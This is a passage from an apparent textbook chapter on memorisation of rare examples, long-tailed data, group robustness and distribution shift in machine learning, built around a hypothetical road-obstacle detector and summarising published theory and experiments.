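The lorry image gains influence relative to the ordinary images as training goes on. For the usual classification loss, the slope with respect to the network's output on an image is equal in size to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. An untrained detector that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 has slopes that add up to about 5,000 for the ordinary images and 0.5 for the lorry. Later, the average wrong-answer probability on the ordinary images may fall to 0.0001, for a total of about 1. If the detector still gives "clear"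 a probability of 0.9 for the lorry scene, the slope for that one image is almost as large as the total for all the others. Networks therefore tend to fit rare cases late, and an engineer who stops training early may stop before the network has fitted them.

### Why single examples can matter

One rare kind of case barely affects a model's average error, but thousands of rare kinds together can affect it noticeably. A distribution is long-tailed if kinds of case that are individually rare make up a substantial share of it. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on such data, a learner may have to memorise single examples to get close to the best possible average error.

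Feldman calls a label memorised when the trained model gives it correctly but probably would not if the example had been left out of the training set. The memorisation score is the probability that the model gives the correct label when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. If a network classifies an image of a lorry correctly in 95% of training runs that include the image and in 20% of runs that don't, the score is 0.75. The expected score, averaged over the sample, equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from a negligible difference in sample size.

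In the model behind the theorem, the data are a mixture of N subpopulations, and all the cases in a subpopulation have the same label. The frequency of each subpopulation comes at random from a list of possible frequencies, which are then rescaled to add up to 1. So the learner may know that some kinds are common and others rare, but not which are which. For a learner A,

error(A) ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁·m₁ + τ₂·m₂ + …

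Here m₁ is the number of subpopulations that appear once in the sample and that A gets wrong, m₂ is the same for those that appear twice, and so on. The number τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is a frequency and E averages over the possible ones. The proof rests on the fact that labels carry no information about frequencies. Getting a subpopulation wrong therefore costs exactly its expected frequency, and no learner can do better than the optimal guess on subpopulations it has never seen.

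Ignoring singletons adds substantial error only if the distribution has many subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Subpopulations with much higher frequencies almost always appear more than once in the sample. Much rarer ones can appear as singletons, but so little future data resembles them that learning their labels is nearly useless. Feldman shows that if subpopulations with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n make up a share θ of the distribution, then τ₁ is at least θ/(5n). If no subpopulation has a frequency within a wide enough range around 1/n, ignoring singletons adds negligible error, however many there are.

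An example adapted from the paper shows why a learner needs to memorise the useless singletons too. Half the distribution consists of 5,000 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, and the other half consists of 50 million extremely rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in 100 million. A sample of 10,000 contains about 1,840 uncommon kinds exactly once, and about 5,000 extremely rare ones. The learner can't tell these two groups of singletons apart from the sample. If it guesses at random on all of them in a two-way task, its error rate is about 9 points higher than if it memorises them. A learner that knew the frequencies could skip the 5,000 extremely rare ones with almost no increase in error.

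Feldman also considers a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only examples of their kind in the sample. In a binary classification task, a learner that does no better than chance on singletons has an error rate about 4 percentage points above the lowest possible rate of 8.5%.

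The same argument covers mislabelled examples. If the label of a singleton (the only example of its kind in the sample) is probably right, memorising it is still the best policy. The accuracy lost by not memorising it is proportional to how much likelier that label is than the next most likely one. When a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the learner can detect the error from the other examples of that kind, so memorising the wrong label doesn't help and can do harm.

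### What memorising requires

Memorising the label of one image of an overturned lorry helps only if it changes the model's predictions for other overturned lorries. Feldman calls this condition coupling. He multiplies the added error from failing to fit a singleton, the only example of its subpopulation in the sample, by the strength of the coupling. He proves that coupling can be strong for linear classifiers with a wide margin in high dimensions, provided that different subpopulations are nearly unrelated. For deep networks, he argues that coupling is likely but does not prove it.

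*Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) shows how much a model's performance on rare cases depends on the features it uses to judge similarity. In the paper's artificial language, each word belongs to a concept, such as dairy or vegetable, and sentences with the same sequence of concepts have the same label. "Cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek" and "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce" share a label, although they don't have the same word in any position. Each label has one rare sequence, which appears once in the training set.

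One study covered every possible way of sorting 150 words into five concepts, with 1,000 categories. A rule that copies the label of the most similar training sentence fails on more than 98.4% of new sentences with rare sequences if its features are chosen before seeing the data, whatever they are. With features that identify the concepts, the same rule makes no errors. A network can learn those features from the common sentences, so plenty of ordinary data can also help with rare cases.

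Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Some memorised examples were mislabelled images or outliers, and others were correctly labelled but unusual. Removing the memorised examples from the training set significantly lowered accuracy. They also found direct evidence for coupling in deep networks. In many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, removing the training image greatly lowered accuracy on the test image.

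Memorisation reduces privacy. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks in which every nearly optimal learner must store almost all the information in many singleton examples, including details irrelevant to the task. A single example doesn't show which of its details matter. If the only overturned lorry in the sample is beside a blue sign, the sign's colour could be as informative as the lorry's shape. Brown and colleagues assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which they acknowledge is a significant simplification for images and language.

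Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model, which also limits memorisation. Feldman cites networks that reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers with private training and 92.8% without it, and 98% and 99.2% on MNIST. Private training also adds noise, so reduced memorisation may not fully explain these gaps. But he cites other work in which accuracy fell more for less well represented groups.

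Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, warn against treating rare classes, unusual but valid examples within a class, and noise in the same way. A method that suppresses memorisation to keep out noise can also discard the unusual examples that performance on rare groups depends on.

### Rare features never seen together

A sample may contain overturned lorries and scenes in the dark, but no overturned lorry in the dark. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies when a model that has memorised such separate features can handle their combination.

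The theory covers linear models with more parameters than examples. Suppose a common feature A contributes 2 to the correct answer, and rare features B and C contribute 3 and 4. Many examples contain A alone, so the model learns its value. One example contains A and B, with the answer 5, which leaves 3 for B. Another contains A and C, with the answer 6, which leaves 4 for C. The model then correctly predicts 9 for an example with all three. If B and C had appeared only together, the sample would have determined only their sum, 7. Gradient descent starting from zero would give each 3.5, and the model would be wrong whenever one appeared without the other.

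Rare features seldom coincide when their frequencies fall quickly enough. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the proof requires α above 1 for exact labels and above 2 for noisy ones. With exact labels, the model recovers nearly all the features in the sample, including most of those that appear only once. With label noise of variance σ², an input that combines t rare features, each of which appeared once in the sample, adds an error of order σ²t, ignoring logarithmic factors.

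In an experiment with neural networks, each example consisted of three images, and the task was to predict the sum of their labels. Most were handwritten digits. Ten were characters from Omniglot, a collection of alphabets, and each of these appeared only once in training. The test examples contained two of the ten, a combination absent from training. The test losses were:

| How the network combines the images | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
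|---|---|---|
| Adds an output for each image | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer on | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, but the one that mixed the images failed on new combinations. Strong weight decay made the test losses of the other three networks 5 to 16 times as high, but an engineer looking only at the training losses would hardly have noticed, because those rose only to between 0.02 and 0.05.

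The Omniglot test reused the same ten images, so it measured whether a network can combine memorised images, not whether it can recognise new images of the same characters. A separate experiment tested recognition by making the digit 9 rare in training and using new images of it in the test. Again, networks that processed each image separately did well, and the mixing network did much worse.

The detector's case is less favourable because darkness changes how a lorry looks instead of adding a fixed amount to the answer, and a road photograph does not come with the lorry and the level of darkness already separated. Zhou and colleagues also warn that memorisation can harm performance when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur alongside an irrelevant one.

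### Unequal errors between groups

Differences in error rates between groups of people made it widely known that a low average error can hide a high error on some groups. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The highest error rate of any system was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The test measured finished products, so it could not show how much of the difference came from their training data.

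In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair from 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which 1,387, or 0.85%, showed blond men. With ordinary training, the networks were 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on blond men, the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Most men in the photographs had dark hair, so a network could reduce its loss by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. The errors on blond men added only about half a percentage point to the average error rate.

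A group's error depends on the model's architecture as well as on the number of examples. In the 2025 Omniglot experiment, the same ten images, each seen once, led to a test loss of about 0.2 with one architecture and about 23 with another. Developers who find a high error rate on night scenes might therefore reduce it by changing the architecture or by adding night images.

### Collecting and reweighting

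Collecting more of the rare cases adds information that no change to the training procedure can supply. The company would have to label about a million randomly chosen images to get 100 overturned lorries. If a crude filter flagged one scene in 1,000 and caught 80% of the lorries, the company could run it on a million unlabelled scenes and find about 80 lorries by labelling only the 1,000 flagged images. The enlarged sample would no longer follow the deployment distribution, though importance weights can correct for this. The filter finds only the kinds of cases somebody thought to look for, so it does not reduce the missing mass from cases nobody anticipated.

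Oversampling repeats the rare examples the company already has. Showing the network one image of an overturned lorry 100 times as often has the same average effect on the gradient as giving that image 100 times the weight. The network may fit the image sooner, but the repeats add no information about what other overturned lorries look like.

In networks that fit every training example, the weights may also have little effect on the final model. Take the classifier with one threshold, a negative example at 1 and a positive example at 3. Suppose it turns its input x into a probability with an S-shaped curve of steepness s centred on the threshold. If the positive example has 100 times the weight of the negative one, the best threshold for a given steepness is roughly

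2 − ln(100)/(2s)

At a steepness of 5, the threshold is about 1.5, which leaves extra room for new positive examples. But gradient descent can always lower the loss by making the curve steeper. At a steepness of 10, the threshold is about 1.8, and it approaches 2 as training continues, as it would with equal weights. Byrd and Lipton similarly reported in 2019 that weighting affected deep networks early in training, but that its effect faded as long as the networks could separate the training examples. A loss that requires a wider margin for the rare class avoids this problem because it changes where the threshold settles.

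### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training replaces the average loss with the highest average loss in any group:

minimise over w: max over groups g of L_g(w)

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses after each step. This has the same weakness as fixed weights. Once a network fits every example, all the groups have almost no training loss, even if one of them does badly on new data. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method helped with blond men only when they also stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly:

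| Training | Weight decay | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group | Standard | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group | Strong | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Strong weight decay combined with worst-group training more than doubled accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points. In the Omniglot experiment, however, strong weight decay greatly increased the error on images seen only once. The two results are compatible because a group of 1,387 examples has a pattern that a network can still learn under strong weight decay, while fitting a single example may require memorising it. The combined method is therefore more promising for the detector's 100 night images than for one lorry.

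Worst-group training also needs someone to label the groups. The makers can label night scenes, but Feldman points out that the subpopulations relevant to a learning algorithm need not match categories people would define. Very small groups are also a problem, because one mislabelled image can dominate the loss of a group of five.

### Synthetic cases

The company could also render overturned lorries in a simulator or paste them into existing photographs. That would produce combinations it is unlikely to photograph, such as a lorry on its side in the dark and rain. But 1,000 images made from one photograph still show only one side of one lorry. The network can learn to ignore the background from these images, but it can't learn what other lorries look like.

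The network may also learn to recognise the synthetic images by their rendering or by the edges of the pasted lorry, and then detect almost every synthetic lorry but few real ones. Pasting other objects into scenes with a clear road would make those edges a less reliable clue. The makers would need to test the network on real photographs of overturned lorries, not used to create the synthetic images, to find out whether those images helped.

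## When deployment data come from a different distribution

Premise 5, that the deployment and training distributions are the same, is false for the detector because customers drive more at night than the camera cars did. The larger share of night scenes raises the detector's average error rate from 2.2% to 7.4%, although its error rates stay at 2% on day scenes and 20% on night scenes.

The makers could predict this rise if they knew the two error rates and the new mix. Other kinds of distribution shift are harder to predict.

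### Which part of the distribution changes

Write x for an image and y for its correct answer. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the image, and p(x | y) is the probability of an image given the answer. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define three simple kinds of shift by which factor changes while the other stays the same:

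| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Case for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | 30% of scenes are at night instead of 1% |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | 30% of scenes contain an obstacle instead of 10% |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x) | A new rule counts a plastic bag on the road as "clear" |

Covariate shift does not change the best answer for any image. A detector that gave the best answer to every image would therefore remain the best possible under any mix of day and night, although its average error could rise with the share of night scenes, which are harder. The shift does more damage when a detector has learned good answers only for the kinds of image that were common in training, as may happen with 9,900 day images and 100 night images.

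Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, can change the best answer even though obstacles look the same. Suppose that 10% of training scenes contain an obstacle, and that a certain blurred image shows one with probability 25%. Seeing the image raises the odds of an obstacle from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, which triples them. If 30% of scenes in deployment contain an obstacle, the starting odds are 3 to 7, and tripling them gives 9 to 7, or a probability of 56%, so the best answer changes from "clear" to "obstacle". To correct for this, the makers only need to know how common obstacles are in deployment.

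Concept shift is different because unlabelled images can't reveal it. Plastic bags look the same under the new rule as under the old one, so the makers would need new labels.

Real shifts often combine these kinds. A customer driving in the countryside meets more deer than the camera cars did in town, so dark blurs at the roadside are both more common and more likely to be obstacles. According to Kouw and Loog, learning is often impossible unless the training and deployment distributions are related in a way that a method can exploit.

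### A bound on deployment error

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. With R and Q again standing for the error rates on the training and deployment distributions, every model h in the class satisfies

Q(h) ≤ R(h) + ½d + λ

The first term is the model's error on the training distribution. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R + Q that any single model in the class reaches, so it is small only if one model does well on both distributions. The middle term measures the distance between the two distributions of inputs:

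½d = max over h and h′ in the class of |P_train(h ≠ h′) − P_deploy(h ≠ h′)|

P(h ≠ h′) is the share of inputs on which two models, h and h′, give different answers. The distributions are close if every pair of models in the class disagrees at nearly the same rate on both.

To prove the bound, let j be the model that reaches λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where j is wrong or where the two disagree, so Q(h) is at most Q(j) + P_deploy(h ≠ j). The probability that they disagree is at most ½d higher in deployment than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that probability is at most R(h) + R(j). Since R(j) + Q(j) = λ, Q(h) is at most R(h) + ½d + λ.

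For the detector, suppose that only the mix of day and night differs between training and deployment. If the class contains two networks that agree on every day scene and disagree on every night scene, they disagree on 1% of training scenes and 30% of deployment scenes, so ½d is 29 percentage points. Suppose also that the best joint network errs on 1% of day scenes and 6% of night scenes. Its error rates are then about 1.05% in training and 2.5% in deployment, so their sum, λ, is about 3.6 points. The bound on the detector's deployment error rate is 2.2 + 29 + 3.6, or about 35%, while the actual rate is 7.4%. The bound is loose because the distance term allows for a network that fails on every night scene, while the detector fails on one in five.

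The makers could estimate the distance d from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell the camera cars' images from the customers' images. A low error would mean a large distance. The result can depend heavily on the class of models. In an example from *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020), a linear classifier could not separate two intermingled samples but a nonlinear one largely could, so the samples were close for the linear class and far apart for the nonlinear class.

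A richer class also needs more images to estimate the distance. With m unlabelled images from each distribution, a VC dimension of v and a failure probability of δ, the bound in the survey grows by

4 · √((2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

This adds 32 percentage points when m is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, even for straight lines in the plane, which have a VC dimension of three. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for a network with a million weights.

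Nobody can estimate λ without labelled deployment images, because λ depends on their correct labels. Some methods reduce d by transforming the inputs so that the two distributions look alike. Redko and colleagues warn that this may not be enough if no single model has a low error on both distributions. Brightening night images until they resemble day images would achieve little if it also erased the outlines of dark objects.

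The survey also covers the case where the makers have some labelled deployment images. They can then minimise a weighted combination of the errors on old and new images. The weighting that gives the best bound ignores the old images completely once the number of new ones reaches

v / (½d + λ)²

With ½d + λ at 0.33 and a VC dimension of 1,000, the threshold is about 9,200 images. This calculation minimises a bound on the error, not the error itself, so old images might still help beyond that threshold.

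### Why covariate shift is not enough

Covariate shift means that every image has the same correct answer in training and deployment. Although this seems like a strong assumption, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that it cannot replace either closeness or a good joint model. When a learner has labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the deployment distribution, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small distance d, or only covariate shift and a small λ.

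One of their constructions places the inputs on a line and uses threshold models, which output 1 below some point and 0 above it. In a version with 2,000 evenly spaced points, the training distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the deployment distribution is uniform over the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds, because no point has two different labels. The distributions are also very close, with ½d only 0.001, because two thresholds disagree only on the stretch of line between them, and any stretch contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points.

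A learner trained only on points labeled 0 will probably answer 0 everywhere and so be wrong on every deployment point. No algorithm, however sophisticated, can do well on both this problem and a second one that is identical except that the even points also have the label 0. The training data include no labels for even points, so they are the same in both problems, and the learner gives the same answers. Each answer on an even point is right in one problem and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more.

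When the distributions are far apart, training may not find a model that works on both, even if one exists. Suppose all the training points lie on the left half of a line and have the label 1, while all the deployment points lie on the right half. The model labels every point to the left of a threshold 1 and every other point 0. A threshold at the far right is perfect on both distributions if the deployment labels are all 1, and a threshold in the middle is perfect on both if they are all 0. Both thresholds fit the training data equally well. Similarly, a detector that works both day and night may exist, but images of day scenes alone may not be enough to identify it.

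More training examples don't help in these constructions, because no training example is ever a deployment point. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that the same difficulties arise if the missing points have a tiny probability in training. A large enough sample would then include them, but it might have to be enormous. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that guarantees under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples.

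These are worst cases, and real labels seldom alternate from one point to the next. A lorry at night has much the same shape as a lorry by day, so the detector may recognise it. But that resemblance is an additional assumption that neither covariate shift nor a large sample from the camera cars guarantees.

### Reweighting the training sample

If the sample contains the right kinds of scene in the wrong proportions, the makers can correct the proportions by importance weighting. Deployment risk is an average over the deployment distribution. Multiplying and dividing by the training probabilities turns it into a weighted average over the training distribution:

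Q(h) = Σ p_deploy(x, y) · ℓ = Σ p_train(x, y) · w · ℓ

w = p_deploy(x, y) / p_train(x, y)

Here ℓ is the loss of h on the case (x, y). Under covariate shift, p(y | x) cancels and w depends only on the image. A night image gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and a day image gets 0.70/0.99 ≈ 0.71. Under label shift, p(x | y) cancels and w depends only on the answer. In the example with more obstacles, scenes with an obstacle would get a weight of 3 and clear scenes about 0.78.

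With the day and night weights, the error rate on the training mix becomes

0.01 × 30 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.71 × 2% = 7.4%

which is the deployment rate. The makers can apply the same weights to their 2,000 held-out images and estimate deployment error without labelling any images from customers.

The cost is a loss of precision. If the loss varies equally on all images, a weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average over

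n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

images. This number is called the effective sample size. For 100 night images and 9,900 day images, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 95,000, so the 10,000 images are worth about 1,050.

The shortage of night images causes nearly all of this loss. Adding 900 night images would raise the effective sample size to about 7,200. The company would have to collect about 58,000 more images in the old mix to reach the same figure.

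The held-out set also has few night images, and these 20 or so determine most of the estimate of deployment error. The estimate therefore has a standard error of around 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the unweighted error rate. The makers could easily measure 5% or 10% when the true rate is 7.4%.

Importance-weighted estimates can lose all precision as the training and deployment distributions become more different. In an example from Kouw and Loog, both sets of inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same mean, but the variance is 1 in training and larger in deployment. If the deployment variance exceeds 2, the importance weights have infinite variance. A single training example far from the mean is then likely to get a huge weight and dominate training.

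Weighting also fails for inputs that the training distribution never produces. If the camera cars had never driven at night, there would be no night images to weight, and calculating the weight of a night scene would mean dividing by zero. Each day image would have a weight of 0.7. Since the average weight should be 1, the makers could tell that 30% of deployment scenes were missing from the training data. But some methods estimate the weights from two unlabelled samples and keep them stable by forcing their average to be close to 1. With only day images, that would raise every weight to about 1, and the makers would miss the problem and estimate the deployment error rate at 2%.

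Weights can correct only for differences that the makers measure. Suppose 90 of the 100 night images show lit streets, where the detector errs on 15% of scenes, and 10 show unlit roads, where it errs on 65%. Its average error rate on these night images is 20%, as before. But if customers do 80% of their night driving on unlit roads, their night error rate is 55% and their overall error rate is 17.9%. Weights based only on day and night would still give an overall estimate of 7.4%.

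*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies this problem for text. A language model may lose relevant information when it converts text into a list of numbers. The text may also omit relevant facts, such as who wrote it. The covariate shift assumption can therefore hold given all the relevant facts but fail given only the model's numbers.

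Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error in the risk estimate by a product of several factors. One is the root mean square of the weights, about 3.1 for the detector's training sample. Others measure how strongly the omitted variables affect the weights and the losses. Engineers can't calculate the latter from the observed data, so they have to choose plausible values, for instance by comparing the omitted variables with observed ones. In the paper's experiments, training against the worst case within such a bound gave better results on the deployment distribution than standard adjustments did.

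Reweighting can even make a model worse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly reduces the error in one and greatly increases it in the other. The model's makers could tell which task they had only if they had labels from deployment.

Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights tend to lose their effect as an overparameterised network trains. Once the network fits every training image, the loss on each is almost zero, so reweighting it changes little. Early stopping or strong regularisation can preserve some of the effect. The weighted error estimate from the held-out images doesn't have this problem, because the network has not been fitted to them.

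### More data from the same source

Ten times as many images from the camera cars would include about 1,000 night scenes, and the night error would probably fall. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, tested whether larger training samples help more generally, using eight data sets of table rows with up to about ten million training examples. The tasks included predicting flight delays, cooking times and fraudulent bank transactions. In most of them, the test data came from a later period than the training data. For flight delays, the training data covered 2016 to 2022 and the test data 2024. The researchers enlarged the training samples from 10,000 examples upwards while keeping the test sets fixed, and held out a second test set from the training period for comparison.

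More data usually improved predictions for the later period too. On many tasks the gains continued up to the largest samples, but on a financial forecasting task they largely stopped at about a million examples.

The exceptions depended on how the researchers chose each model's settings and when they stopped training. When they used validation data that resembled the shifted test data, performance on the shifted test generally held steady or improved as the sample grew. Using validation data from the training period instead made little difference with small samples. But with about a million examples or more, models chosen this way could keep improving on data from the training period while getting worse on later data. This was clearest for neural networks predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees, mostly had smaller gains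 or milder losses.

Network size may be part of the reason. The researchers trained 95,700 small networks of different widths and settings. On the training period, larger networks did better on almost all the data sets, and their advantage grew with sample size. Under distribution shift, networks with about 100,000 parameters were already among the best on most data sets. Choosing a network by its performance on the training period therefore tends to favour extra size that brings no benefit later. A large sample may also let a network learn weak patterns that don't last, such as the delays at one airport during a single year.

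The detector's makers could avoid some of this by choosing settings on labelled images from customers' cars, and they might not need many. In a further experiment with stronger shifts, Rubachev and colleagues found that varying the validation set from 5,000 to 40,000 examples made little difference to the neural networks.

In the same experiment, researchers trained weather models on data from late spring and tested them on data from July. Adding more late-spring examples would still have given the models none from July. The researchers also tried TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that takes the training examples as part of its input instead of adjusting its weights to them. Adding the validation examples to that input improved its predictions under distribution shift. But on all three tasks in the experiment, adding more examples from the earlier period eventually made the predictions worse.

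Detectors of machine-written text also perform worse on unfamiliar data. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to classify academic texts as human-written, machine-written or mixed. It was 93.7% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 72.7% accurate on an unfamiliar kind. After further training on a validation set of the unfamiliar kind, its accuracy on that kind rose to 91.5%. Training on several collections of text at once also helped, but detectors still performed far worse on a collection left out of training than on familiar ones.

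Some performance measures can miss this kind of failure. On a collection it had not trained on, one of the detectors scored a random machine-written text higher than a random human one 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts, it caught only 4.2% of the machine-written ones. On unfamiliar subjects, detectors often classified human writing as machine-written with near certainty.

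### Accuracy on the line

Even when shift raises the error rate, the model that does best on familiar data may still be the best choice. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers on familiar and shifted test sets. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on one set against its accuracy on the other, using rescaled axes. For many of the shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, so a classifier that did better on familiar images usually did better on shifted ones, by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues called this pattern "accuracy on the line".

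Accuracy can fall substantially in deployment even when the models keep the same ranking. Suppose three detectors are 96.8%, 97.8% and 98.8% accurate on held-out images from the camera cars, and 90.6%, 92.6% and 94.6% accurate in customers' cars. The ranking is the same in both places, but even the best detector errs on 5.4% of scenes in deployment, 4.5 times its error rate on the held-out images.

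Accuracy on familiar data is not always strongly correlated with accuracy on data from a different distribution. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted images and for a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. Rubachev and colleagues cite studies that found positive correlations in tabular data, but they also cite Teney and colleagues (2023), who found negative correlations in some real data sets. When the correlation is negative, choosing the model that is most accurate on familiar data can mean choosing a worse one for deployment.

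Sanyal and colleagues (2025) showed how label noise and irrelevant features can together produce a negative correlation. A network may memorise a mislabelled example by giving small weights to features unrelated to the answer. These weights do little harm while the features stay within their usual range, but they can change many predictions if the features take unusual values in deployment. With more training data, the network has more mislabelled examples to memorise, so accuracy can rise on the training distribution while falling on the deployment distribution. The tabular models chosen on data from the training period behaved similarly, although the study did not establish that label noise was the cause.

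The detector's makers can check for the pattern if they have labelled images from customers and several earlier detectors to compare. They could not use a line for the shift from day to night to predict how well the detector would work in a country with different road signs.

### What broad pretraining changes

Many engineers start with a network that others have pretrained on a broad collection of data, then fine-tune it on their own examples. Photographs from the web include many night scenes, so pretraining could give the detector features that also work in the dark. Suppose pretraining lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.5% by day and from 20% to 8% at night. The detector would then err on about 1.6% of the training mix and 3.5% of deployment scenes. The gap between these rates would fall from 5.2 to 1.9 points, but the shift itself would remain, because night scenes would still make up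 1% of the company's training images and 30% of its customers' scenes.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web, shows how much diverse training data can help. It was 76.2% accurate on ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, as accurate as a conventional network that had trained on them. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of some of the same objects, CLIP was 88.9% accurate and the conventional network 37.7%. But the web contains many drawings, so these images probably differed less from CLIP's training data than from the conventional network's. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that CLIP was robust mainly because its training images were diverse, and that the captions and training method contributed little.

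Pretraining is less useful when the deployment inputs resemble nothing in the pretraining data. Kouw and Loog give the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, whose images differ from those of other scanners because of its calibration and settings. A dataset of web photographs would contain few such images, if any.

Fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit of pretraining. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning all of a pretrained network's weights with training only its last layer. Averaged over ten data sets, fine-tuning all the weights gave about 2 percentage points higher accuracy on data from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, but about 7 points lower accuracy on data from a different distribution.

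Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested whether pretrained language models still perform well when users' requests change. They used WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models, and grouped the English ones by date, type of user and location. They fine-tuned three pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 sets of requests and responses, which produced 81 models. In each test, GPT-4o judged whether one of these models or an "oracle" gave the better response. The oracle was the same pretrained model fine-tuned on requests from the same period, user group or place as the test requests.

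| What differed from the test requests | Similarity of requests (0 to 1) | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. The similarity measure, MAUVE, averaged 0.96 for random samples of requests. Across the three kinds of shift, the judge preferred the better-matched model in 73% of comparisons on average. This figure does not measure a fall in accuracy, and the preferred response may have been only slightly better.

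Losses were about twice as common between user groups as between periods, even though requests from different groups were slightly more alike, so similarity alone does not account for the results. One reason may be that the oracle for a later month could also train on earlier months, so its data overlapped with the other model's period, whereas different user groups had no such overlap. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly, so an oracle might have trained on near copies of the test requests.

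Pretraining did not eliminate the disadvantage, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the smaller ones. Seegmiller and Preum also measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text poorly. The shifted requests differed much less from random samples in perplexity than on the other measures, perhaps because the models were pretrained on so much text. A model can therefore predict a request well and still respond to it less well than a model fine-tuned on similar requests. The study included no models without pretraining, so its results do not show how much pretraining helped.

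Pretraining offers little protection against concept shift. A network pretrained on a million pictures of plastic bags may recognise them on any road, but it still needs examples labelled under the new rule to learn that the bags now count as "clear".

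## Models that score alike in training and behave differently in deployment

The company trains one detector, but the same images and code could have produced many others. A random number generator sets the initial weights and the order in which gradient descent uses the images, so changing its starting value, called the seed, gives a different network.

Suppose training with two different random seeds produces two detectors that each make errors on 2.2% of scenes from the training distribution. The first makes errors on 2% of day scenes and 20% of night scenes, as before. The second makes errors on 1.8% of day scenes and 40% of night scenes. In deployment, the first makes errors on 7.4% of scenes and the second on 13.3%. The makers could compare the two on the 20 or so night images in their held-out set, but they would expect about four errors from the first and eight from the second, and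 chance could easily hide that difference.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may still differ greatly on other data. The model the engineers get then depends on the random seed or on some tendency of the optimiser, such as a preference for flat minima.

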